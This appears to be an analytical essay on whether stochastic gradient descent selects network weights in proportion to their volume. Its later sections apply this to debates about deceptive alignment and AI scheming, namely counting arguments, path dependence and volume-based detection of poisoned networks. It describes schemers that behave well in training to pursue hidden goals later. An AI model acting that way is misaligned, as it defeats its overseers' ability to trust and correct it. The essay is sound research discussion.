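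*How to think about overparameterized models*, a 2021 forum post, argues for the claim geometrically. To fit N training examples, a network's k parameters have to satisfy N equations. If k is much larger than N, the solutions form a surface with at least k − N dimensions. The parameters of very large networks move only slightly during training, so gradient descent should take each starting point to roughly the nearest solution. The density of trained networks at any point on the surface is then the total density of the starting points closest to it. After some admittedly hand-wavy approximations, this becomes proportional to the prior density at that point, as Bayes' rule would require.

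The post says of these approximations, "I haven't seen anyone check directly", but suggests that the Oxford results would not hold robustly without them. The approximations would produce a function-level match, but so could other things. The argument also assumes that the weights barely move, as in lazy training, so it is weakest for networks that build new mechanisms during training.

### Basins and volumes

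Skalse gave a different argument, that training will find functions roughly in proportion to their volume if functions with large volumes also have large basins of attraction and SGD amounts to "going down a random basin (weighted by its size)". The same reasoning could apply to mechanisms.

Basin size and volume can differ, though. Suppose a single parameter is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 10. The loss is zero from 2 to 3 and from 8 to 9, and it rises to a peak at 4 between these stretches. The stretches have equal volumes, but gradient descent reaches the first from starting points below 4 and the second from starting points above 4, so it ends in the first 40 per cent of the time and in the second 60 per cent.

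Small discrepancies like this one hardly matter when volumes are extremely unequal. The Oxford group uses this heuristic to explain the function-level match, and Louis (2024) recounts it as a conjecture. If one function has 10^20 times the volume of another, SGD could favour the smaller one by a factor of 1,000 and still almost never find it. But two mechanisms for the same function may have similar volumes. In the threshold network for XOR they differed by a factor of two, so a tenfold preference could turn odds of 1:2 into 5:1 or 1:20, depending on which mechanism SGD favoured. The inference is therefore reasonable when the mechanisms' volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, but weak when they are similar.

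Some regions of weight space have volume but almost no basin, so SGD rarely reaches them. Furman, who defends a broadly Bayesian view of deep learning in the 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, gives the example of pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute with a secret key but look random without it. Some settings of a large network's weights contain the key, so the function has positive volume, and a Bayesian learner with enough data would find it. SGD can't find it in a reasonable time, because doing so would break the cryptography that relies on such functions. Parity functions, which indicate whether an odd number of certain inputs are 1, are also easy for a Bayesian learner and can be hard for SGD.

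Furman also points out that two parameter settings that compute the same function have the same loss but can have different gradients, so they can behave differently under further training. What SGD learns early can also affect what it learns later, whereas random sampling doesn't learn things in any order. Even so, Furman thinks there is a good chance that the Bayesian account gives about 80 per cent of the explanation.

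### Sampling around a single minimum

An older paper, *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017), addresses a narrower question than the weight-level claim, though it sounds like a proof of that claim. It studies SGD with a constant learning rate, which first moves towards a minimum of the loss and then bounces around it because each batch gives a slightly different gradient.

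With one parameter θ, let the loss near the minimum be aθ²/2 and let b² be the variance of the gradient across single examples. For learning rate ε and batch size B, the values of θ that SGD visits settle into a bell curve with variance εb²/(2Ba). The Bayesian posterior for N examples is also a bell curve, with variance 1/(Na), so the two match if ε = 2B/(Nb²). With many parameters, they generally match only approximately, and Mandt and colleagues worked out which settings bring them closest.

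Mandt and colleagues' theory assumes that the loss rises in every direction from the minimum, which is false when the minimum lies on a surface of perfect solutions. The theory also covers only the time after SGD has settled near one minimum. They say it is hard to generalize about the earlier search, but that search selects one mechanism over another. The Oxford group usually stopped training at the first epoch without errors, so the weights had little time to move around once they fit the training data.

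Some training methods do sample the weights by posterior probability. One is Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every weight at each step. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives the correspondence for a two-layer network. With noise temperature T and weight decay γ, a long enough run samples from a posterior whose prior variance is T/γ. But shrinking the noise to zero doesn't extend this result to ordinary training. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that it can matter whether the noise goes to zero before or after the training time goes to infinity. With even a little noise and unlimited time, a network can escape from any solution and reach the others, while a network trained without noise can stay where it first stopped.

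### What gradient descent conserves

Conservation laws allow a direct test of whether training samples weights by volume. In a network with one linear hidden unit, with incoming weight u and outgoing weight w, the output is uw times the input. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to uw, then gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes u at the rate −gw and w at the rate −gu. Both u² and w² therefore change at the rate −2guw, so u² − w² stays constant.

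Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved the general version for fully connected networks of linear or ReLU units. For every hidden unit, gradient flow conserves the sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights. A posterior sampler has no starting point, so it need not conserve any such quantity.

Suppose the single unit has to copy its input, so that uw must equal 1, and both weights are drawn initially from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Gradient flow reaches a solution from almost every start and leaves u² − w² unchanged, so this difference lies between −1 and 1 in 59 per cent of networks both before and after training. Drawing weights at random and keeping only those whose product is very close to 1 puts it in that range 40 per cent of the time. Every network in both groups copies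 its input, so the two methods produce the same function with different distributions of weights.

The noise in SGD causes another departure from sampling by volume. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) showed that batch noise pushes each unit towards a particular balance between its incoming and outgoing weights. For the single unit, u² − w² shrinks towards zero, whereas adding Gaussian noise to the weights makes it wander without limit. They conclude that SGD reaches some solutions more often than others with the same training loss. The effect depends on gradients differing between examples, so it stops once a network fits every target exactly.

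Symmetry can also prevent SGD from reaching some weights at all. Two hidden units that start with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, a talk at CBMM, an MIT research centre, describes subspaces that SGD can't leave if it starts inside them, whatever the batches or learning rate. A random start almost never lies exactly in such a subspace.

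The weight-level claim is therefore false if taken literally. But changing the balance between u and w only rescales the hidden unit and doesn't change the mechanism. A defender could still argue that SGD samples by volume if networks that differ only by rescaling are counted as the same network.

### Two routes to the same function

This weaker claim can also fail. Suppose the network also has a direct connection with weight p from the input to the output, so that it multiplies its input by p + uw, and it is trained to multiply by 4. All three weights are initially drawn from normal distributions with standard deviation 0.1.

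Random sampling favours solutions with small weights, because large weights are rare under the prior. Among the solutions of p + uw = 4, the sum p² + u² + w² is smallest when p = 1 and u and w are both √3 or both −√3. The sum is then 7, compared with 16 when only the direct connection contributes (p = 4 and u = w = 0). The initial distribution is so narrow that p lies between 0.7 and 1.3 in nearly all sampled solutions.

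Gradient flow behaves differently. If e is the remaining error, 4 − p − uw, then p grows at the rate e, u at the rate ew and w at the rate eu. Because u and w start close to zero, the hidden route grows slowly at first while the direct connection grows quickly. Solving these equations gives a median p of about 3, with p above 1.7 in more than 99 per cent of runs. SGD with small steps follows the same path, because every training example pushes the weights in the same direction.

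All these networks multiply every input by 4. But when the hidden unit is held at zero, a typical sampled network multiplies by about 1 and a typical trained network by about 3. Both kinds use the hidden unit and the route that bypasses it, so they differ only in degree, but rescaling the hidden unit does not remove the difference.

The starting weights were deliberately small, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Rejection sampling would need more than 10^150 draws to find a single solution, so training has to move the weights far from where random initialisation would put them. If the standard deviation is 1, p is typically around 1.2 under both methods, and the two distributions overlap heavily. In this network, volume predicts mechanism well only when solutions lie close to typical starting points.

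### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian learning, describes how posterior probability divides among different internal solutions. Its main measure is the local learning coefficient, λ. Take a solution w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1)

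where c is a constant and m is a whole number that usually matters less. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so more of the nearby parameters are almost as good as w*.

For the loss x², the condition x² < ε leaves an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. For x² + y², it leaves a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Each parameter that contributes a squared term like these adds 1/2 to λ, and a parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. For x⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ is only 1/4.

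With n training examples, the posterior tolerates an excess loss of about 1/n. The weight of a region with loss L is therefore roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) n^(−λ)

If two internal solutions have the same loss but coefficients of 7 and 8.5, this formula makes the first more probable by a factor of n^1.5, or about 32,000 for 1,000 examples. *Patterning* (2026) uses λ to determine which of several equal-loss algorithms has the highest posterior probability. More data can thus change how often random sampling produces each mechanism, even if both fit all the data equally well.

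A simpler but less accurate solution can lead when there are few training examples and fall behind as the number of examples, n, grows. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), the simpler solution stays ahead as long as n/ln n is below the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. With differences of 10 and 0.01, it would stay ahead up to about 9,100 examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies similar reasoning to delayed generalisation and gives exact formulas for λ in shallow networks that do and don't learn features.

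Skalse has criticised the theory as an explanation of generalisation because a solution with a small λ need not be simple in any everyday sense. A reply under *My criticism of singular learning theory* explains that λ measures how hard a solution is to represent with a particular model's parameters, while Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a function, doesn't depend on the model. λ's dependence on the model is useful for comparing mechanisms, because two mechanisms for the same function can have different values of λ even though the function has only one Kolmogorov complexity.

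These results are about the posterior, and the theory is exact for Bayesian learning, "not directly for stochastic gradient descent" (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Recent work has narrowed the gap in places. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that added noise moves training along the surface of solutions towards its more singular parts, where λ is smaller. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) comes closest to supporting the weight-level claim for SGD itself. It relates SGD's long-run local behaviour to a modified Bayesian posterior over the weights, but with limits on which regions SGD can reach. Because of those limits, SGD could produce mechanisms in different proportions from the posterior.

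Much applied work does not address how training reached its solution. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, takes already trained parameters and studies a Bayesian model of their neighbourhood. If this approach succeeds, it would show that the posterior is useful for probing a trained network, but not that SGD selected the network by volume.

### A comparison with visible internal solutions

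*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compared SGD with the posterior in a network whose internal solutions are easy to recognise. The network is trained to compress six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two hidden values and then reconstruct them. Each input has two weights, which we can draw as an arrow in a plane. In many of the network's solutions, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. If the polygon is a hexagon, the network represents all six inputs; if it is a pentagon, the network ignores one.

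The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon (0.048 against 0.069) but a higher learning coefficient (8.5 against 7). It fixes one more arrow and one more bias, a total of three parameters, which adds 3/2 to the coefficient. The theory predicts that the pentagon will be more probable under the posterior when there are few examples and the hexagon when there are many, with the switch at about 600. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with a Markov chain for ten datasets of each size and classified the samples by counting the polygons' corners. The switch came between 600 and 700 examples, so the theory describes random sampling well here.

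They then trained networks by SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs began close to four-cornered solutions with high loss, and another 400 began from samples from the posterior given only 100 examples. SGD paused at the same kinds of solution that dominate the posterior. As the loss fell in steps, the estimated learning coefficient rose, much as the posterior moves to more complex solutions with more data.

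But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the main switch in the posterior. They suggest that training can miss such a switch if the two regions are far apart or separated by a high barrier, and they see "no necessary relation" between transitions in the posterior and transitions in training. Their more modest hypothesis is that every jump during training has a counterpart in the posterior. Their analysis supported this for most of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for two.

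This is good evidence that SGD and the posterior can share a set of internal solutions and still move between them differently. It doesn't show how often ordinary training would reach each solution, because no run started from a standard random initialisation. The pentagon and the hexagon also compute different functions, so the experiment couldn't test how often either method arrives at one mechanism rather than another when both compute the same function.

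### Same features, different encodings

In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of networks that had reached similar performance, some by grokking and others by improving steadily. They switched between the two by multiplying the initial weights by a constant, keeping the architecture, data and weight decay the same.

One task was addition modulo 113, and the networks for it had a single hidden layer. In both groups, most hidden units responded to the sine and cosine of one frequency. The other task was to classify 16 × 16 grids of up and down spins, a standard model of magnetism, as ordered or disordered. Whether or not the network had grokked, every unit in the final hidden layer tracked the grid's energy, which depends on how many pairs of neighbouring spins point in opposite directions.

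The networks encoded these features with different efficiency. Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero and measured how quickly accuracy fell. On modular addition, some steadily trained networks kept their accuracy much better than grokked ones. With stronger weight decay, removing 95 per cent of one configuration's weights lowered its accuracy by 5 per cent. This high compressibility disappeared when they raised the batch size from 64 to 200, and it didn't appear in the magnetism task. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference talk by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, added handwritten digits as a third task and reported the same overall pattern.

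The shared features are some reason to think that training can find similar mechanisms by different routes. But the measurements were mostly correlations and frequency patterns, and two networks can share those while combining the features differently. The group also didn't compare its networks with random samples. It estimated local learning coefficients for modular addition and found no relation between them and compressibility, so the differences in encoding can't be interpreted as differences in volume, at least as λ measures it.

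### How to test mechanisms directly

A direct test would compare the shares of mechanisms within one function. XOR, with its two known mechanisms, would be a good place to start. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Choose an architecture that SGD can train, such as two hidden ReLU units, and one initial distribution for all the weights and biases.
2. Draw networks from that distribution and keep those that compute XOR on all four inputs.
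3. Train other networks from the same distribution by SGD until they compute XOR, recording how many never do.
4. Hold each hidden unit at zero in turn and classify the network by the functions that result, ignoring the order and scale of the units. Fix the categories in advance, and hide from the classifier which method produced each network.
5. Compare the share of each mechanism in the two groups.

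The sampling should take little compute. If random draws compute XOR as often as in the threshold version, 13 million draws would give roughly 10,000 networks that compute it. With 10,000 networks from each method and a mechanism that makes up a third of them, the mechanism's share would rarely differ between methods by more than two percentage points by chance alone. A second batch of random samples would show whether the classification is reliable.

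The experiment would be a stricter test if it were repeated with a narrower range of biases, which changed the shares considerably in the threshold network. If volume governs mechanism, changing the initial distribution should shift the shares under SGD by about as much as it shifts them under random sampling. Continuing some of the SGD runs after they first fit the data would also be useful, since batch noise and weight decay could change the mechanism later.

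The test looks only at networks that compute XOR, so a difference in the shares would be a difference in mechanism alone, which is the part of the chain-rule split that function counts don't measure. Close agreement across several initial distributions would be the first direct evidence for the inference, though only for very small networks. A larger test could use the Oxford group's Boolean functions of seven inputs, or modular addition, which trained networks can solve by more than one algorithm.

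For image classifiers, Peleg and Hein have shown how to collect random and SGD-trained networks that fit the same images. Comparing their mechanisms would be harder, because the networks label new images differently and nobody has a complete list of the ways such a network can work. Researchers could still apply a fixed set of interventions to both groups and compare the results among networks that agree on a chosen set of test images.

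## How the results are used in arguments about deceptive alignment

A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training to protect other goals that it can pursue later. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a 2022 talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes such a model as "behaviorally indistinguishable" during training from one that has the intended goals. Whether training produces one or the other depends on the inductive biases of training, meaning whatever makes it favour one solution over another that fits the data equally well.

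The sampling experiments seemed to show SGD's inductive biases. If training works much like drawing random parameters until a network fits the training data, one can ignore the details of training and ask which kind of model takes up more of the parameter space.

### Path dependence

Hubinger's talk covers both high and low path dependence, which is how sensitive the final network is to the details and order of its training. If path dependence is high, one has to follow training step by step to predict the result. In that case, Hubinger argues, a model will probably understand its own training before its goals exactly match the intended ones, which makes deception possible. If path dependence is low, similar training runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, and one can compare the finished models directly. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because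 of the Oxford experiments.

Those experiments compared the probabilities of strings of test labels under gradient descent and under random sampling, but the talk describes them as comparing the probability of "a particular final set of weights". If they had compared weights, the conclusion about mechanisms would have followed directly, because the weights determine the mechanism.

Low path dependence is also different from sampling by volume. A random sampler has no training path, yet its results can vary a lot. Of the random threshold networks that compute XOR, a third use one mechanism and two thirds use another. So even if SGD matched the posterior perfectly, that would show only the odds of each outcome, not that all runs converge. This also weakens some of Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised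 very differently, but random samples from a broad posterior would differ too.

Hubinger's other main example of low path dependence is grokking, or delayed generalisation, which suggests that long training can erase the effects of early training. But grokking is also evidence against the function-level match between SGD and Bayesian sampling when training stops as soon as the network fits the data, as it did in the Oxford experiments.

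Soon after the talk, Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger wrote about path dependence in more detail and described themselves as "mostly agnostic" about how much of it there is. They broke the idea into eight questions, including how much training runs differ, whether early circuits survive to the end of training, and whether one can predict the outcome by inspecting the candidate solutions alone. They grouped these questions because they suspected that the answers are correlated. The sampling results bear mainly on the question about prediction, and only on predicting which function a network learns.

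Drawing on the Oxford work, Hebbar and Hubinger suggested that if SGD is approximately a Bayesian sampler, developers might be able to approximate a chosen prior, such as one that penalises long programs or large circuits. In a footnote, one of them reports mostly disbelieving the qualitative conclusions people draw from the Oxford work, but doesn't give reasons.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter reported training a small ReLU network on toy data with a penalty on large weights for about the first 100 steps. The penalty changed the boundary between the two classes, and the change lasted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended. Another commenter, who had expected almost no path dependence, accepted that deliberate nudges can work but clarified that they had only expected ordinary random runs to end up alike. The Oxford experiments used only ordinary random starts, so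 they don't show whether an early nudge would last.

### Simple functions and simple goals

Hubinger compares finished models using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris about three people who all follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus Christ has the same values as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible requires. Blaise Pascal has other interests and obeys only to stay out of hell, which makes him the deceptive one. Hubinger then asks "how many models are in each model class?" There is essentially one Christ, but there are several Luthers, who identify the Bible in different ways, and many Pascals, because a Pascal can have almost any goal.

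Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines this reasoning at length. Carlsmith calls deceptively aligned models that seek power "schemers". He estimates a probability of about 25 per cent that standard training methods would produce a schemer if the model is goal-directed, somewhat above human level and understands its own situation. The report's "strict counting argument" is that a great many goals would motivate scheming, while few other goals earn high reward, so SGD will probably select a schemer.

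Carlsmith doubts the last step because it assumes SGD is equally likely to pick any individual model. Similarly, a diner who prefers Mexican food may choose a Mexican restaurant even in a town with ten times as many Chinese ones. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, which he calls "unprincipled and informal". In this version, a model could become a schemer in so many ways that the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to dismiss it.

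If SGD sampled parameters by volume, the strict counting argument could use volumes instead of the number of goals, which would supply its missing step. Carlsmith uses the Oxford work more cautiously, as possible evidence that SGD favours simple functions, and says he hasn't looked into it in any depth. He then asks whether a preference for simplicity would favour schemers, since training could give them whichever goal is simplest.

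But "simple" means different things in the two arguments. For the Oxford group, a function is simple if its string of outputs has a short description. Hubinger and Carlsmith consider the length of the program that the network implements, and Carlsmith also considers the number of parameters the network uses to implement it. An honest model and a schemer that give the same answers on the tested inputs have the same output string, so a bias towards simple output strings can't favour either of them.

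Carlsmith also estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Every capable model needs concepts such as honesty, so the saving comes only from how easily the network can turn a particular concept into a goal. If the network has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion, and it may need extra parameters for reasoning about when to deceive.

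Fifty parameters are a negligible share of the network's capacity. But under a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit, saving 50 bits multiplies the odds by 2^50, or about 10^15. The same arithmetic applies to any extra parameters that scheming requires. So a small difference in parameters could be decisive if SGD samples networks by volume, but it hardly matters if SGD only benefits from the freed capacity. The label counts can't show which description of SGD is closer to the truth.

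### Two models, one function

Participants in the debate assume that an honest model and a deceptive one give the same answers on every tested input. The sampling experiments would count the two models as the same function, so a match between P_SGD(f|S) and P_B(f|S) would not show how often SGD or Bayesian sampling produces a deceptive model.

An example from Hubinger's talk has the same structure. A network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and is then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. According to the talk, networks always go by colour, although shape would have fitted the training data equally well. If colour and shape also went together in the test set, we couldn't tell from label counts whether a network was detecting colour or shape.

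The two models needn't agree on every possible input, since a deceptive model would behave differently once it could safely pursue its other goals. A listener asked Hubinger whether "model space" meant behaviour or parameters. He replied that a network can implement the same function, meaning the same behaviour on all inputs, in several ways, but that the mapping is "pretty close" to one-to-one. The uniqueness theorems give some support to a near one-to-one mapping for wide, shallow networks with continuous inputs. But the Oxford functions cover only about a hundred test inputs, so the match between SGD and random sampling doesn't extend to behaviour on all inputs, which Hubinger's argument needs.

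The match would extend to deception if SGD also sampled the weights by volume, at least across regions with different mechanisms. Deception gives a particular reason to doubt that it does, because a random sampler can produce a complete schemer in a single draw, while SGD has to build one through many small changes, each based on the current loss. A model that pretends to be aligned needs other goals, an understanding of its training and a reason to connect the two. The order in which these develop could determine whether deception appears at all, but the volume of a region of weights doesn't depend on that order.

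### Second-order deviations

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised an objection that applies even to functions. He thinks most properties relevant to alignment may depend on the "second order" deviations that the Oxford paper acknowledges, rather than on the first-order match between SGD and Bayesian sampling.

Shah's example is GPT-3's answer to the question "how many bonks are in a quoit". The first-order result gives good reason to expect an answer in English words rather than a random string of characters. Second-order effects could determine whether the model answers "three" or points out that the question makes no sense. Shah allowed that random sampling might strongly favour one of these answers, and that SGD might too, but he thought this was hard to know.

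Suppose random sampling favours one answer over another by 2:1. If SGD's probability for each answer can differ from the sampling probability by a factor of three in either direction, the odds under SGD could be anywhere from 18:1 to 2:9. The two methods would still seem to agree well on a plot that covers many orders of magnitude. Deviations large enough to matter in practice do occur, since changing only the optimiser could more than double the average error on MNIST.

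Shah's objection differs from the problem of mechanisms because it concerns different outputs, such as "Three" and "that's a nonsense question." A precise enough count of functions could show how often SGD and random sampling give each answer.

Shah was replying to a commenter who had asked whether grokking is evidence against the sampling account. The commenter reasoned that if the general solution is simpler than memorisation, random sampling should find it first, which isn't what happens in training. If it isn't simpler, a random sampler that found it would soon return to memorising. Shah answered that grokking is a special case in which about one solution generalises well and has a far higher prior probability than anything else. He saw no reason to expect results from MNIST to apply to grokking.

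### Counting functions or counting algorithms

The dispute over what to count became explicit in February 2024, when Belrose and Pope attacked Carlsmith's argument with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In their parody, networks that generalise have to compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit can do almost anything on new data, so there are "more" ways to overfit and SGD should produce networks that overfit.

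Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those problems perfectly, and almost all of them fail on new ones, yet trained networks generalise. They conclude that SGD doesn't sample uniformly from the functions that fit, and that counting gives no reason to expect schemers. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

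In a comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger agreed that the parody's conclusion is false but disagreed about why its argument fails. He used the example of data points on a straight line. A great many programs compute the same line, since one can add comments or other useless code to the shortest of them. An argument that a learner should memorise the points, because there are many ways to memorise them and only one way to continue the line, overlooks all these programs.

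Programs of a fixed length illustrate the effect. Suppose each program has 100 bits, computing the line takes 20 of them, and memorising the points in some particular way takes 60. The remaining bits can take any value, so 2^80 programs compute the line and 2^40 memorise the points in that way. Similarly, in the threshold unit, the constant function 1 fills 13 times as much of the parameter space as AND.

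Hubinger therefore argued that a sound counting argument has to count algorithms, not functions. Nora Belrose, who also doubts that networks have determinate algorithms, replied that counting functions at least makes it clear why there might be more schemers. She considered it an empirical claim that more parameter settings correspond to scheming than to honesty, and she saw no argument for this claim, which she thought could easily be false.

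The sampling experiments support Hubinger's correction. Volumes predict which functions SGD finds far better than a uniform count does, so the huge number of bad functions shows little by itself. But the experiments support Belrose's reply just as much. Nobody has measured how much volume honest and deceptive networks fill, and the experiments did not distinguish between networks with the same outputs. Even with those measurements, the argument would still need evidence that volume predicts which of these networks SGD finds.

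Belrose suggested the neural network Gaussian process as a more realistic prior for counting. Hubinger said this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but warned that it is hard to connect such low-level properties to deception. Belrose challenged him to produce such an argument, saying she hadn't seen one. Because the Gaussian process has no hidden layers, it could compare honest and deceptive models only on inputs where their outputs differ, and only if someone could specify those outputs in advance.

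Belrose and Pope's low estimate also goes beyond the evidence. In his reply to them, Carlsmith pointed out that the absence of overfitting counts against schemers only if SGD favours some property that generalising networks have and schemers lack. A schemer could do well on both training and test data, so it needn't resemble an overfitted network. Belrose and Pope propose such a property. They suggest that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This is a reasonable hypothesis about the whole function a network computes, but an honest model's answer may also have to change sharply when someone adds the word "not" to a question.

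*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later forum post, attributes the disagreement to the choice of what to sample. It draws an analogy to a classic puzzle about an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle. The probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than the triangle's side is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one draws the chord. Similarly, counting goals can give a different answer from counting parameter settings. A commenter proposed considering every possible setting of the weights in an enormous transformer, and expected only a vanishingly small fraction of those that produce a superintelligent model to produce a friendly one.

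The post's author thought this a more reasonable starting point than counting goals, but replied that selection can make a rare property common. For example, few of the possible genomes for an organism as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution has favoured legs. Sampling parameters also still requires choosing a distribution, and in the threshold network for XOR, the mechanisms' shares depended heavily on the range of the biases.

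### Measuring volumes around trained networks

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) made Belrose's empirical question easier to study. The method changes a trained network's weights along random directions and measures how far they can move in each before the outputs diverge from the original's by more than a set limit, usually an average of 0.01 nats. It uses these distances to estimate the network's "local volume", the probability that randomly initialized weights would land in the surrounding region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

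With exponents this large, a small relative difference would determine which kind of network an exact volume sampler produces. If the exponents for two kinds of network differed by only 0.001 per cent, one kind would be 10^3,600 times as probable as the other. This is the best reason to think that volume could determine whether training produces deception, but it doesn't show which kind would have the larger volume. SGD's biases might also grow with the size of the network, in which case volume might no longer outweigh them.

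Scherlis and Belrose think it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the exact Bayesian posterior. They consider it more realistic that training reaches each low-loss region in proportion to its volume, even if it favours some points within a region over others. This weaker hypothesis would be enough for the inference about deception if honest and deceptive networks lay in separate regions. Their study estimated volumes but didn't count how often training reached each region.

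In one experiment, Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters in the usual way, and another with an added loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. The second, "poisoned" network generalised worse. The two networks behaved indistinguishably on clean training images, but the poisoned one had a smaller local volume by the end of training, even when they measured it using only those images.

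Local volume can therefore reveal differences that training behaviour doesn't, which label counts on the same images could not do. The result is also mild evidence for Belrose's view that hidden bad behaviour might take up less of the parameter space. But the poisoned network would do badly on an ordinary test set, whereas a schemer would be expected to do well. The poisoned network also had the larger volume for much of training, until about step 30,000. Scherlis and Belrose hope their estimates can eventually help detect scheming, but they didn't test a deceptive model, and they say it is unclear how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

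They also suggest estimating the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, which would measure SGD's inductive bias almost directly. To study deception, the measurement would have to separate starting points by the mechanism they lead to, because honest and deceptive models can behave the same way at the end of training.
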